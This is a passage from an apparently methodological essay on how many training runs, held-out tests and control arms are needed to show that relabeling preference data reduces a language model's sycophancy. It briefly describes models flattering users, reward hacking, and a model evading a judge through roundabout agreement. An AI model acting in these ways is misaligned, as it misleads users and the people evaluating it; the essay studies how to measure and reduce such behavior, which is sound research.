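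The five runs averaged 0.53, while the 24 runs of the crossed design averaged 0.29. Sahu and Pandey attribute the gap to different data draws. They may be right, but 0.29 is well inside the five runs' wide interval, so chance could also explain the gap.

They also argue that runs on the hardest task fall into two groups, failures and successes. They used a dip test, which measures how far a distribution departs from having a single peak. On ten runs it gave p = 0.07, which they say rejects a single peak, but it does not at the usual 5% level. They also found that a mixture of two normal distributions fits better than one, but a single normal distribution poorly describes scores bunched near the limits of 0 and 1. The individual scores make two groups plausible, but ten runs are too few to settle the question. The estimate that about 30% of runs fail is also rough, since 3 failures in 10 are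 compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%.

In a calculation about the whole field, they took a published gain of 7.7 points on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of tasks in phone apps, and asked how often a comparison of single runs would show a loss instead. Assuming a σ of about 30 points, as on their hardest task, they got 33% to 44%. The arithmetic is correct, because the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of about 42 points. But that σ comes from a single action that the model learns in only some runs, while AndroidWorld averages success over many tasks, and averages vary less. With a σ of 5 points, the comparison would have the wrong sign about 14% of the time, and with 2 points, about 0.3%.

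### Varying the settings and the data as well

As a remedy, Bouthillier and colleagues propose randomizing as many sources of variation as possible, including the data split and the hyperparameter search. In their experiments, repeating the search with everything else fixed produced about as much variance as new initial weights did. But a hundred runs took 1,070 hours in total with a fresh search for each, compared with 21 hours when all of them reused the settings from one search. They therefore recommend, as a compromise, searching once and randomizing everything else.

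In a retraining experiment, the two arms can share each new condition. A team might pick a base model, a data draw and a learning rate, train one run in each arm, and then pick new ones for the next pair of runs. If a certain base model is more sycophantic than average in both arms, that excess cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other. What doesn't cancel is variation in the effect itself, for example when relabeling helps one base model more than another. Call the standard deviation of the true effect across such conditions τ. With m pairs of runs, the variance of the average difference is

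τ² + 2σ²/m if all pairs share one condition

(τ² + 2σ²)/m if every pair has its own

Suppose σ is 4 points and τ is 3. With ten pairs under one condition, the standard error appears to be 1.8 points, but it is 3.5 for the effect in general. Running one pair under each of ten conditions lowers it to 2.0 with the same number of post-training runs. If τ is zero, varying the conditions doesn't reduce precision, though the team still has to set them up.

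This changes how much of the evidence above applies to retraining experiments. The 2.7 points that Chang and colleagues attribute to the base model measure differences between models, and an unknown part of those differences would cancel in a comparison between two arms. Their 150 models all had the same post-training data, so they can't show how much the effect of changing that data would vary between pretraining runs. The effect can vary between models from different developers, as Fraser and colleagues' contrary result for GPT-4o-mini showed.

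A team that varies several sources of randomness needs error bars that account for all of them. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap for this purpose, along with a set of BERT models pretrained with different seeds. The method resamples the pretraining seeds, the fine-tuning seeds and the test examples, and recomputes the result each time, but it can't make up for a small number of base models. When Chang and colleagues resampled their three base models for one recipe, they had to discard 117 of 1,000 samples because each contained the same base model three times.

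### One base model or data in general

The main reply to this view is that many researchers don't need an answer about base models in general. Suppose a company finds that its chat model flatters users and wants to know whether its preference data is the cause. The base model's weights are already fixed, and the company is asking how different data would have changed them. Another pretraining run would produce a different base model, whose behavior wouldn't answer that question. Bouthillier and colleagues accept a stronger version of this argument. They write that when someone compares finished models and has no control over their training, the only variation left is in the test data.

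The same reasoning applies to each of the other sources, so the wording of a claim determines what has to vary. In the running example of the relabeled preference pairs:

| Claim | What the runs must vary |
|---|---|
| This relabeled model flatters less than that original one | Nothing; only the test prompts matter |
| Relabeling these particular pairs reduces flattery in models trained from base model M | The post-training seed |
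| Relabeling pairs from this source reduces flattery in models trained from M | The seed and the data draw |
| The same, under any reasonable settings | The seed, the data draw and the hyperparameters |
| Relabeling such pairs reduces flattery in language models | All of these and the base model |

The reply is convincing for the upper rows, and it fully answers the objection for a team investigating one model. It doesn't support a paper that trains from one base model and concludes that a type of data causes a type of behavior. That conclusion covers base models the paper never tested, including ones that don't exist yet. Developers regularly replace their base models, so even a company may need the broader claim when it decides how to label data for its next model.

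The obvious obstacle to repeating pretraining is compute. In the refusal study, pretraining a 1B model took about 745 GPU-hours and post-training it took about 30. Using published base models takes less compute, and because they differ in their data as well as their seeds, they provide a broader test than new runs on the same data. Among the DataDecide models, changing both the pretraining data and the pretraining run had almost the same effect on which prompts a model refused as changing the run alone, so models from other recipes were nearly as good a check as new seeds. But all of those models had the same architecture and training code. Base models from different developers differ in more ways, so if an effect fails to appear in one of them, the team won't know whether the cause was the data, the design or chance in a single pretraining run.

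## How many runs each kind of claim needs

Once a team has decided what to vary between runs, the number of runs it needs depends on the effect size, the run-to-run standard deviation and the claim it wants to make. Three runs per arm can be plenty to show that a data change has an effect, while fifty may be barely enough to show that it has no side effects.

### The formula for runs per arm

Suppose each arm has n runs and the scores in both arms vary normally with the same σ. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then, as before,

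SE = σ · √(2/n)

A two-sided test at the 5% level calls a difference significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, because chance alone produces a larger one only 5% of the time. If the true effect is Δ, the observed differences scatter around Δ. For 80% of them to pass the threshold, Δ has to lie 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So Δ must be at least (1.96 + 0.84) · SE, and solving for n gives

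n = 2 · (z_α/2 + z_β)² · σ² / Δ²

Here α is the false-alarm rate the team accepts when there is no effect, and z_α/2 is the matching threshold in standard errors, 1.96 for an α of 5%. β is the chance of missing a real effect, so power is 1 − β. z_β is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. At 80% power the formula comes to about 16 · (σ/Δ)², so halving the effect or doubling σ quadruples the number of runs.

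The formula treats σ as known, but a team usually has to estimate it from the same few runs. A t-test allows for this by raising the threshold. With two runs per arm, the difference has to exceed 4.30 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. The threshold falls to 2.78 with three runs, 2.31 with five and 2.10 with ten. Adding one run per arm to the formula's answer and then rounding up comes close to the exact result. For an effect equal to σ, the formula gives 15.7 runs per arm and the exact calculation gives 17.

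### A budget based on a σ of 5 points

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies the formula to many experiments run on one or a few GPUs. When σ is 0.05, or 5 points, detecting a 5-point effect takes 16 runs per arm, a 3-point effect takes 44, and a 2-point effect takes about 99. Verma concludes that most small gains reported for reinforcement learning are based on too few runs to meet this standard.

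The arithmetic is right, but the σ of 0.05 is doubtful. Verma warns that the formula needs the spread across independent training runs, not across checkpoints or test samples. The chapter describes 0.05 as a seed-to-seed figure but doesn't name the experiment behind it. An appendix lists seed spreads for eight models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, and these average 0.055. Two of the eight are the starting models, which had no reinforcement learning, yet their spreads are 0.041 and 0.032. Without retraining, a model's scores can vary only because it samples different answers, so these seeds probably changed the decoding, not the training. On 30 problems, sampling alone can produce a spread of up to 9 points.

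The same doubt applies to the book's tip to store the base model's weights in NF4, a 4-bit number format. Verma reports that this cut the runs needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. Those figures match an effect of 4.5 points and AIME standard deviations of 0.085 for the ordinary format and 0.029 for NF4. If the seeds changed only the decoding, the comparison doesn't measure how much training varies. And with four scores per model, a gap that large between the standard deviations would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

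One caption in the book also contradicts the formula. It calls a 5-point gain defensible with three seeds, but the table above it rates three seeds as "suggestive" and requires 16 for "defensible". When σ is 5 points, three runs per arm would detect a 5-point effect only about one time in six.

### The running example

The team in the running example saw agreement with false claims fall from 30% to 22%. Suppose it scored each model on 500 prompts. If the test set were the only source of error, the standard error of the difference would be

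√(0.30 · 0.70/500 + 0.22 · 0.78/500) = 0.028

The 8-point fall is 2.9 times as large, which gives a p-value of about 0.004. That p-value applies only to the two finished models.

A claim about the labels has to include σ for each of the two runs. If σ is 5 points, the standard error becomes

√(0.028² + 0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.076

The fall is now 1.05 standard errors, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 29% of the time. Adding prompts hardly helps, since even with 5,000 per model the full calculation gives 1.12 standard errors, compared with 9.2 from the test-set calculation.

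To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 8-point effect, the team needs 16 · (5/8)² = 6.25 runs per arm, which rounds up to 7. The t correction raises this to 8, and including each run's test-set error raises it to 9. The two arms together therefore need 14 to 18 runs, although the experiment looked finished after two.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

The team might try to avoid doing more runs by counting answers instead. Three runs per arm on 500 prompts give 1,500 answers per arm. If the team treats all of these answers as independent, an 8-point difference is five standard errors, with a p-value below one in a million. If it treats each run's agreement rate as one observation, the same difference is 1.8 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.14.

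As with the pooled screens of Sahu and Pandey, only the second calculation supports a claim about the data. The first makes a mistake that Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls pseudoreplication, which means counting related observations as if they were independent. In the guide's example, a network simulation records a million packet delays in one run. All of those delays come from a single experimental unit, so a standard error calculated with a sample size of one million is far too small.

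In the running example, the correlation between two answers from the same run is only about 0.013, but its effect adds up over 500 prompts. One run's 500 answers carry about as much information on the average agreement rate as 66 answers, each from a separate run.

Krishnamachari recommends reducing each run to one number and computing all statistics from those numbers. This is simple and usually sufficient. It loses one piece of information, however, which is how the result depends on the choice of test prompts. The Multi-Bootstrap from the MultiBERTs project keeps it. To apply it to two arms, a team arranges the scores in a grid with one row per run and one column per prompt, then repeats these steps a few thousand times:

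1. Draw runs at random with replacement, separately within each arm.
2. Draw prompts at random with replacement, using the same prompts for both arms.
3. Average the selected scores in each arm and record the difference.

The middle 95% of the recorded differences forms the interval.

The bootstrap works poorly with very few runs. With three runs per arm, it understates the standard error from training by about 18% on average, compared with 5% for ten runs. The simplest bootstrap interval for one arm's average also can't extend beyond that arm's lowest and highest scores. If scores are distributed symmetrically, all three runs will fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so an interval labeled 95% contains the true average at most 75% of the time. A t interval is safer for small arms if the scores are roughly normal.

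### How the answer changes with σ

The right number of runs depends heavily on the behavior and the training method. In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) report some of the lowest published spreads between runs. They had a small Gemma model write its own exercises from a list of topics and learn from a copy of itself that could see the answers. Across three seeds, accuracy on general-knowledge questions rose by 10.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.8, so seed noise could not plausibly explain the gain.

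The next table lists measured values of σ from lowest to highest, in percentage points. The last two columns give the runs per arm needed for 80% power in a t-test, assuming each σ is exact and ignoring any additional test-set error.

| Source | Score | Runs | σ | Runs per arm, 8-point effect | Runs per arm, 3-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick and colleagues | Average of three benchmarks | 3 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |
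| *SD-Search* | Average of seven question sets | 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Sick and colleagues | Grade-school math | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Chang and colleagues | Refusal rate, varying only the post-training seed | 150 | 2.1 | 3 | 9 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Greek reasoning | 3 | 4.4 | 6 | 35 |
| Sahu and Pandey | Agent stops after ordering | 5 | 6 | 10 | 64 |
| *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* | Share of Democratic answers, least stable setup | 33 | 7.6 | 16 | 102 |
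| Sahu and Pandey | Agent clicks the form field | 5 | 26 | about 170 | about 1,200 |
| Sahu and Pandey | Agent clicks the search filter | 5 | 35 | about 300 | about 2,100 |

Detecting the same 8-point effect can take anywhere from 2 runs per arm to about 300, so no fixed number of runs suits every experiment. Krishnamachari suggests ten seeds as a practical minimum and thirty as comfortable. With ten runs per arm, the smallest effect an experiment can reliably detect is about 1.3 points if σ is 1 and about 40 points if σ is 30.

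Scores on small benchmarks can vary more than the averages in the table suggest. In *SD-Search*, scores on a set of 125 questions had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Scores for a single agent action are far from normally distributed, so the last two rows are only rough estimates.

The σ for sycophancy could fall almost anywhere in the middle of the table. A team that assumes a σ of 1 point because accuracy averages vary that little may plan three runs per arm when it needs sixteen.

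### What a small pilot reveals about σ

A team can estimate σ with a pilot by training on the unchanged data a few times before it plans the experiment. If s is the standard deviation of n normally distributed scores, then (n − 1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the three Greek runs, where s was 4.4 points, this gives a 95% interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

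Detecting an 8-point effect takes 3 runs per arm at the lower end of that interval and 189 at the upper end, so the pilot does little to narrow down how many runs are needed.

Estimates of the run-to-run standard deviation, σ, improve slowly as pilots get larger. With five runs, the 95% interval for σ extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured value, and with ten runs, from 0.7 to 1.8 times. Because the required number of runs scales with σ², even a plan based on a ten-run pilot can include only a third of the runs it needs.

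A cautious team can plan with a higher σ than the one it measured. After three runs, there is an 80% chance that σ is less than 2.1 times the measured value. For the Greek runs, planning with 9.3 points instead of 4.4 raises the number of runs needed to detect an 8-point effect from 6 per arm to 23. Pilot runs on the unchanged data can count toward that arm if nothing else in the setup changes and the team didn't use the pilot scores to choose what to test.

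After their pilot, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many runs they would need for 90% power. Detecting their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per arm, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would have taken about 40. They couldn't do that many runs in either case, so they stopped interpreting differences in accuracy and turned to behaviors that had changed far more.

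### Showing that an effect exists

An existence claim needs the fewest runs of any kind of claim when the effect is large compared with σ. For 80% power, it needs 3 runs per arm if the effect is five times σ, 4 if it is three times σ, 6 if it is twice σ, 17 if it equals σ, and 64 if it is half of σ.

These figures assume that scores are normally distributed, and three or four runs are too few to check that. A permutation test doesn't need the assumption. The 1 in 20 chance given earlier for complete separation with three runs per arm applies only if the team predicted which arm would score higher. A two-sided test also counts complete separation in the opposite direction, so its smallest possible p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to divide the scores between the arms.

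| Runs in each arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

This test needs at least four runs per arm to reach the 5% level, and four are enough only if the two arms' results don't overlap at all. With three, no effect is large enough to reach that level, so a claim that the arms differ has to rely on a gap between them far larger than any plausible σ.

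An existence claim needs even fewer runs when the comparison is with one fixed model. Sahu and Pandey compare their repaired agents with the untrained agent, which has no training variance, so the 2 in the formula becomes 1. They estimate that five runs or fewer are enough. That is slightly too low for their hardest task, where the repaired agents' average success rate was 53%, the untrained agent's was 5%, and σ was 35 points. With the t correction, that task needs about seven runs.

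A retraining experiment can't use this shortcut. Comparing relabeled runs with the starting model shows whether training on the relabeled data changes the behavior, but not whether the new labels matter, because training on the old labels might have changed it just as much. To test the effect of the new labels, the team also needs runs trained on the old labels, and those runs vary too.

### Estimating the size of an effect

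"Relabeling cuts sycophancy by 8 points" is a stronger claim than "relabeling cuts sycophancy." Suppose a team does the planned 8 runs per arm, σ is 5 points and the observed difference is exactly 8 points. The 95% interval for the difference is then 2.6 to 13.4 points, so the effect is clearly real but could be minor or very large.

For an interval of plus or minus h, the number of runs per arm is approximately

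n = 2 · 1.96² · σ² / h²

If σ is 5 points, an interval of ±4 points takes 14 runs per arm after the t correction, and ±2 takes 50. A large effect takes as many runs to measure this precisely as a small one, because the true effect doesn't appear in the formula. Most academic teams don't need such precision and can report the interval they have without basing any conclusion on the exact figure.

### Comparing two fixes

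Suppose the team also tries deleting the suspect pairs instead of relabeling them, with 8 runs in each of three arms and a σ of 5 points. Relabeling lowers agreement by 8 points (p = 0.006) and deletion lowers it by 5 points (p = 0.07). The difference between the two fixes is 3 points, or 1.2 standard errors (p ≈ 0.25), so the results don't establish that relabeling works better than deletion, let alone that only relabeling works.

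For this claim, Δ is the difference between the fixes, which is usually much smaller than the effect of either one. Detecting a 3-point difference would take 45 runs per arm. Sahu and Pandey estimated that they would have needed about 46 runs each to separate two of their repairs, whose success rates were 18 points apart with a σ of about 30 points. They therefore describe the two repairs as belonging to the same tier of difficulty.

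Claims that a fix works better in one setting than another need even more runs. To show that relabeling helps one base model more than another, a team needs an unchanged and a relabeled arm for each base model. The estimate is the difference between the two effects, and its variance is twice that of a single effect estimate. Detecting an 8-point gap between the two effects takes about 13 runs in each of the four arms, or 52 in total. If one effect is 8 points and the other is 4, the gap is only 4 points and the total rises to about 200.

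### Showing that there are no side effects

Papers about a fix often cite a nonsignificant difference as evidence that the fix leaves general ability intact. This evidence is weak when there are few runs. With three runs per arm and a σ of 5 points, a test would miss a real 5-point loss about five times out of six.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The team first chooses a margin M, the largest change it would consider harmless. It can claim that there is no meaningful side effect only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −M and +M. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a loss larger than M and one against a gain larger than M. If the true difference is zero, 80% power requires approximately

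n = 2 · (1.645 + 1.28)² · σ² / M²

For a margin of 3 points, this gives 3 runs per arm if σ is 1 point and 49 if σ is 5, after a small correction. If the fix truly lowers the score by 1 point, the distance to the margin shrinks to 2 points, and an experiment with σ of 5 points needs 78 runs per arm instead of 49.

Some null results rule out little. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos compared selected reasoning examples with random ones, the 90% interval for the benefit of selection ran from about −10 to +11 points.

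A claim of no side effects needs the fewest runs when σ is small, as it often is for an average over several benchmarks. But that average can hide a loss in one skill, so the team has to decide in advance whether its claim is about the average or about each skill.

### Showing that a fix is reliable

"Relabeling usually reduces sycophancy" is a claim about the average, while "relabeling reliably removes it" is a claim about the worst runs. Suppose a run either succeeds or fails, and none of n runs fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

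p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 66% |
| 5 | 45% | 83% |
| 9 | 28% | 96% |
| 29 | 10% | over 99% |
| 59 | 5% | over 99% |

Three successful runs do not rule out that a procedure fails most of the time. A team needs nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 30% of runs.

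Failure rates of this size do occur. Sahu and Pandey rescored 23 runs on their hardest task, counting only the screens where the right action was to click the search filter, and found that 7 had failed badly. The true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 53%. Five runs were too few for the dip test to detect the split between failed and successful runs (p = 0.38).

If relabeling makes bad runs rarer without changing the typical run, the average will move only a little, so the team should also compare failure rates. Reducing the failure rate from 30% to 10% would be valuable, but detecting that difference directly takes about 60 runs per arm. A smaller experiment can still be informative if the team reports every run's score rather than only an average and a standard deviation.

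### Testing many behaviors at once

The calculations so far assume a single test. A team that retrains a model usually measures sycophancy, refusals, honesty, math and several other things on the same runs, because additional tests take little extra work. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%.

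The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With ten behaviors, each test has to reach p = 0.005. In the running example, this raises the requirement from 8 runs per arm to 13. A permutation test with five runs per arm can't reach 0.005, because its smallest possible p-value is 0.008.

Krishnamachari proposes choosing one primary metric before the experiment and reporting the others as secondary, which needs fewer runs. The main claim then needs no correction, but only if the choice really comes first. Verma describes a comparison of four ways to stabilize the training of a mixture-of-experts model. One method had the best validation accuracy at step 40, but another reached the highest training reward over the full 100 steps, which the first method never completed. Someone who picked the metric afterward could have presented either method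 as the winner.

Adding runs until the result becomes significant raises the false-alarm rate. A team that tests its data after each of five equal batches of runs, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has a false-alarm rate of about 14% instead of 5%. It can avoid this by fixing the number of runs in advance or by using a stricter threshold for each test.

### Why weak experiments exaggerate

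An experiment with too few runs is likely to miss a real effect. When it does detect one, it tends to overstate the effect's size, because only an unusually large difference can be significant. Suppose relabeling truly lowers sycophancy by 3 points and the team knows that σ is 5 points. With three runs per arm, the difference has to reach 8 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction is at least 2.7 times the true effect.

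| Runs per arm | Power | Average significant result in the right direction | Share of significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 16.9 points | 12% |
| 3 | 11% | 10.0 points | 3% |
| 8 | 22% | 6.3 points | under 1% |
| 45 | 81% | 3.3 points | under 0.1% |

This happens even if every team is honest and runs only one test. In the earlier calculation about publication, teams withheld results below 5 points. Here the selection comes from the significance test, which has a higher threshold when the evidence is weaker.

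Exaggerated estimates also lead later teams to plan too few runs. A team that reads about a 10-point effect and plans for 80% power with σ at 5 points will do 6 runs per arm. Against the true effect of 3 points, that experiment has only about 15% power. It will probably miss the effect, and the team may wrongly conclude that the effect doesn't exist.

Verma's corrections include two results of this kind. With one seed, a 32B model appeared to gain 10 points on the AIME from reinforcement learning, but its average gain over four seeds was 2.5 points. In another comparison, the ordinary number format scored 6.7 points higher than NF4 with one seed, but NF4 scored 2.5 points higher on average over four seeds. Those seeds probably varied only the sampled answers, but the same selection affects training runs. A team planning a replication should therefore set Δ to the smallest effect that would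 matter to it, not the effect the first paper reported.

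## Which held-out tests and control runs the claim needs

Enough runs can establish that relabeling lowered the average score on a test, but not that the score measures flattery or that the new labels themselves caused the drop. Held-out tests, which use prompts that played no part in training, help establish what the score measures, and control arms help identify what caused the drop.

### Why more runs cannot rescue a poor test

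A fault in the test is another flaw that every run shares, so adding runs only makes the wrong number look more certain.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, scored two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7B model, on 200 arithmetic word problems. The older checkpoint got 2.5% and the newer one 13.5%. But the models sometimes answered a problem and then invented another, and the scoring program could take its number from the invented problem. A second program, which ignored everything after the start of a new question, gave the older checkpoint 41.5% and the newer one 14.5%. After further training of the older checkpoint, the average over 16 runs had barely changed under the original program (3.1%) but had dropped to 28.8% under the second. More runs would make both averages more precise but wouldn't show which program scored the answers correctly.

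How a model generates its answers can matter just as much. Verma describes a 14B model that seemed to gain 16.7 points from reinforcement learning when it answered directly, but lost 23.6 points, on average over four seeds, with its written-out reasoning on. Which figure matters depends on how people will use the model.

In the running example, a model that contradicted every user or refused to discuss claims at all would agree with 0% of the false claims, which is a perfect score. If the new labels push every run toward one of these behaviors, fifty runs will all look like successes.

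### Five tests for the relabeled model

The team can rule out most of these explanations with five tests. The sizes in the table are reasonable targets for an effect of about 8 points.

| Test | Explanation it rules out | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh prompts of the same kind | The model memorized examples, or the team tuned its method to familiar prompts | 500 prompts |
| Other domains and wordings | The change is limited to the topics and phrasings in the relabeled pairs | 1,000 prompts over at least five domains |
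| Behaviors that should stay the same | The model has become contrary, evasive or less capable | 1,000 prompts per behavior |
| A judge not trained on the same preferences | The model has learned to please a judge that shares the reward model's errors | The 500 fresh prompts, plus human labels on 200 answers per arm |
| Prompts that share no source with the altered data | The model has learned quirks of the people, templates or models that produced the data | 500 prompts from two or more new sources |

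The claim needs, at minimum, a test on new prompts of the same kind as those used in training. The team sets these prompts aside before training and doesn't look at the results on them while developing the method. A lower agreement rate on them shows that the model generalized beyond the relabeled examples, but possibly not far.

Testing other domains shows how far the change extends. Li and colleagues measured this for emergent misalignment, using 822 prompts from real chats in place of the usual eight questions. They calculated each prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data in the base model's internal activations. The farther a prompt was from that data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure is somewhat inflated because it comes from groups of up to 20 prompts and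 from whichever layer of each model gave the strongest correlation, though the pattern appeared in many layers. If relabeling works similarly, a team that changed pairs about politics might see a large effect on political claims, a smaller one on medical claims and none on arithmetic. It should report each domain separately, because an average would depend on which domains it tested.

Agreement with true claims is the most important behavior to keep unchanged. If agreement falls from 30% to 22% on false claims and from 95% to 87% on true ones, the model disagrees more often but is no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. The team should also check needless refusals, answer length and general ability.

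A judge is a person or model that decides whether an answer agrees with the user. If the team uses a judge model trained on the new labels, it may favor the relabeled arm because both learned from the same preferences. Human judges can also share a reward model's weaknesses. In the disputed study by Wen and colleagues, RLHF raised performance as rated by human evaluators by 9.4 points while the true score fell by 1.8, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). The team should therefore check answers against known facts where it can.

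A judge distorts the comparison most when it makes different errors in the two arms. Suppose relabeling leaves true agreement at 30% but teaches the model to agree in a more roundabout way, and the judge misses a quarter of those answers. The measured rate would fall to 22.5%, almost exactly the team's result, and every new run would reproduce it. People can catch this by labeling 200 answers from each arm without knowing which arm each answer came from. About 60 of the relabeled arm's answers will be agreements, enough to measure a 25% miss rate to within about 11 percentage points. Even in careful work, scores from different judges can correlate only modestly. Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.60 between their AI judge and human scores on 200 answers, and about the same correlation between different AI judges.

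New sources matter because held-out prompts often come from the same source as the training data. In Mao and colleagues' arithmetic test, no problem appears in both training and testing, but the two sets can share templates. The test therefore covers new prompts but not new sources. A team that generated its preference pairs with one language model should take some test prompts from people and some from a different model. Testing an agent on the trajectories it trained on is the extreme form of this mistake and inflates the score.

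### What the test sizes buy

Verma lists the sampling error for scores near 50%. The other columns apply the same formula to scores near 30% and 5%. Each entry is half the width of a 95% interval for one finished model, in percentage points.

| Prompts | Score near 50% | Score near 30% | Score near 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±9.0 | ±4.3 |
| 500 | ±4.4 | ±4.0 | ±1.9 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±2.8 | ±1.4 |

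How much a larger test helps depends on σ. If σ is 5 points and agreement is near 30%, increasing the test from 100 prompts to 500 reduces the number of runs needed by up to 37%, but increasing it from 500 to 1,000 reduces that number by only another 7%. If σ is 1 point, increasing it from 500 to 1,000 reduces the number by up to 40%. These are upper limits because using the same prompts in both arms already cancels some of the test error.

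Tests for side effects need more prompts because the team is trying to show that a difference is small. Suppose accuracy is 80%, σ is 1 point and the team wants to rule out a change of more than 3 points. It needs up to about 6 runs per arm with 1,000 prompts, or up to about 34 with 100 prompts.

The number of prompts can overstate how much a test covers. Five wordings of one false claim give less information than five different claims, because a model that accepts the claim in one wording will often accept it in the others. A test with 1,000 prompts over five domains measures the average for those domains well, but it still samples only five domains. Each domain's score, based on 200 prompts, has an error of about ±6 points.

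### Reward-model accuracy as a substitute

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is probably a poor guide to how a policy trained against it would behave. In the results from Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models with nearly equal accuracy often chose different answers. A team that relabels the pairs and trains a new reward model therefore has reason to run RLHF as well, even though that takes much more compute.

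*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason. Accuracy depends only on which of two answers gets the higher reward, but policy training also depends on how far apart the rewards are. If a reward model gives almost the same reward to every answer the policy is likely to write, the policy gets a weak signal and improves slowly, even if the ranking is perfect.

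They call the relevant quantity reward variance, a term that is easy to misread in a discussion of repeated runs. For a prompt x it is

Var[r(x, y)], with y sampled from the policy π(· | x)

Reward variance is the spread of the rewards that one reward model gives to different answers from one policy. It is unrelated to σ, the spread between training runs. High reward variance is often useful, but a high σ makes experiments harder to interpret.

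To test the idea, Razin and colleagues used a strong public reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained five reward models on its labels, varying how many of the training answers came from the policy. They built a sixth that ranked every answer correctly but gave the answers similar scores. They then put all six on a common scale and trained a 2.8B policy three times with each.

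| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the policy's true improvement after one pass |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on answers from a standard dataset | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Average of accuracy and reward variance | 0.94 |

The perfectly accurate reward model produced much slower improvement than less accurate ones. But with only six reward models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the negative correlations don't show that accuracy does harm. They also depend heavily on the sixth model, which the team designed to be accurate and unhelpful. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy still protects against reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without getting better. With longer training, policies that learned from imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner or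 got worse.

Later work with ordinary reward models also finds a weak link between accuracy and true improvement. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each, with three runs per combination. The rank correlation between the two stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, even for versions of accuracy that ignore mistakes unlikely to affect training. *R-Align* (2026) likewise found that accuracy predicts little for reward models that explain their choices in writing. A score that also counted whether the explanation was right predicted much better.

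A reward model's accuracy predicts policy performance better when the benchmark resembles the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) found that, across 17 reward models, accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy performance, while accuracy on a benchmark about cultural knowledge explained over 60%. Accuracy also predicts performance well in best-of-n selection, which requires only a good ranking. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between accuracy and best-of-n performance across 113 reward models.

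In the running example, good accuracy on the new labels shows that the reward model learned them. To find out whether the policy flatters less, the team has to train and test policies.

### Three control arms

If all five tests go well, the relabeled model does flatter less. Three control arms help show whether the choice of labels is the reason. Both of the random arms below are placebo arms, meaning that they get a change of the same size without the part thought to cause the effect.

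| Arm | What the team does | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged data, rerun | Trains again on the original labels with new seeds and the current code | The original model was an unusual run, or the software has changed since |
| Random relabeling | Changes the labels of the same number of randomly chosen pairs | Any change of that size would have reduced flattery |
| Random removal | Deletes a random set of pairs as large as the suspect set | Training on less data reduced flattery |

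The original model can't serve as the unchanged arm, because it may be the best of several runs and the training libraries may have changed since it was trained. Verma traces one result that "wouldn't reproduce" to a software dependency update, though the failure first looked like seed variation. The team should therefore train both arms during the same period with the same software versions.

Random relabeling matters as a control because label noise weakens everything a reward model learns. Suppose the team changed 2,000 of 40,000 pairs, or 5%. Flipping a random 5% instead would turn an 88% preference into an 84% one, so the reward model would learn a gap of about 1.7 units instead of 2. If the original data rewarded flattery, random flips would weaken that reward too, and the policy might flatter a little less.

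Suppose agreement with false claims is 30% in the unchanged arm, 27% after random relabeling and 22% after the real relabeling. The real relabeling then lowers agreement by 8 points, but only 5 of those points are specific to the chosen pairs. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about twice as many runs as detecting an 8-point one.

Random flips are an imperfect placebo because most of them replace good labels with bad ones, whereas the real relabeling may mostly correct mistakes. A closer placebo would have the same relabelers review pairs unrelated to flattery, then apply as many of their changes as the real relabeling made. The placebo pairs should also resemble the real ones in topic and length, since a difference in length alone misled Rao and colleagues.

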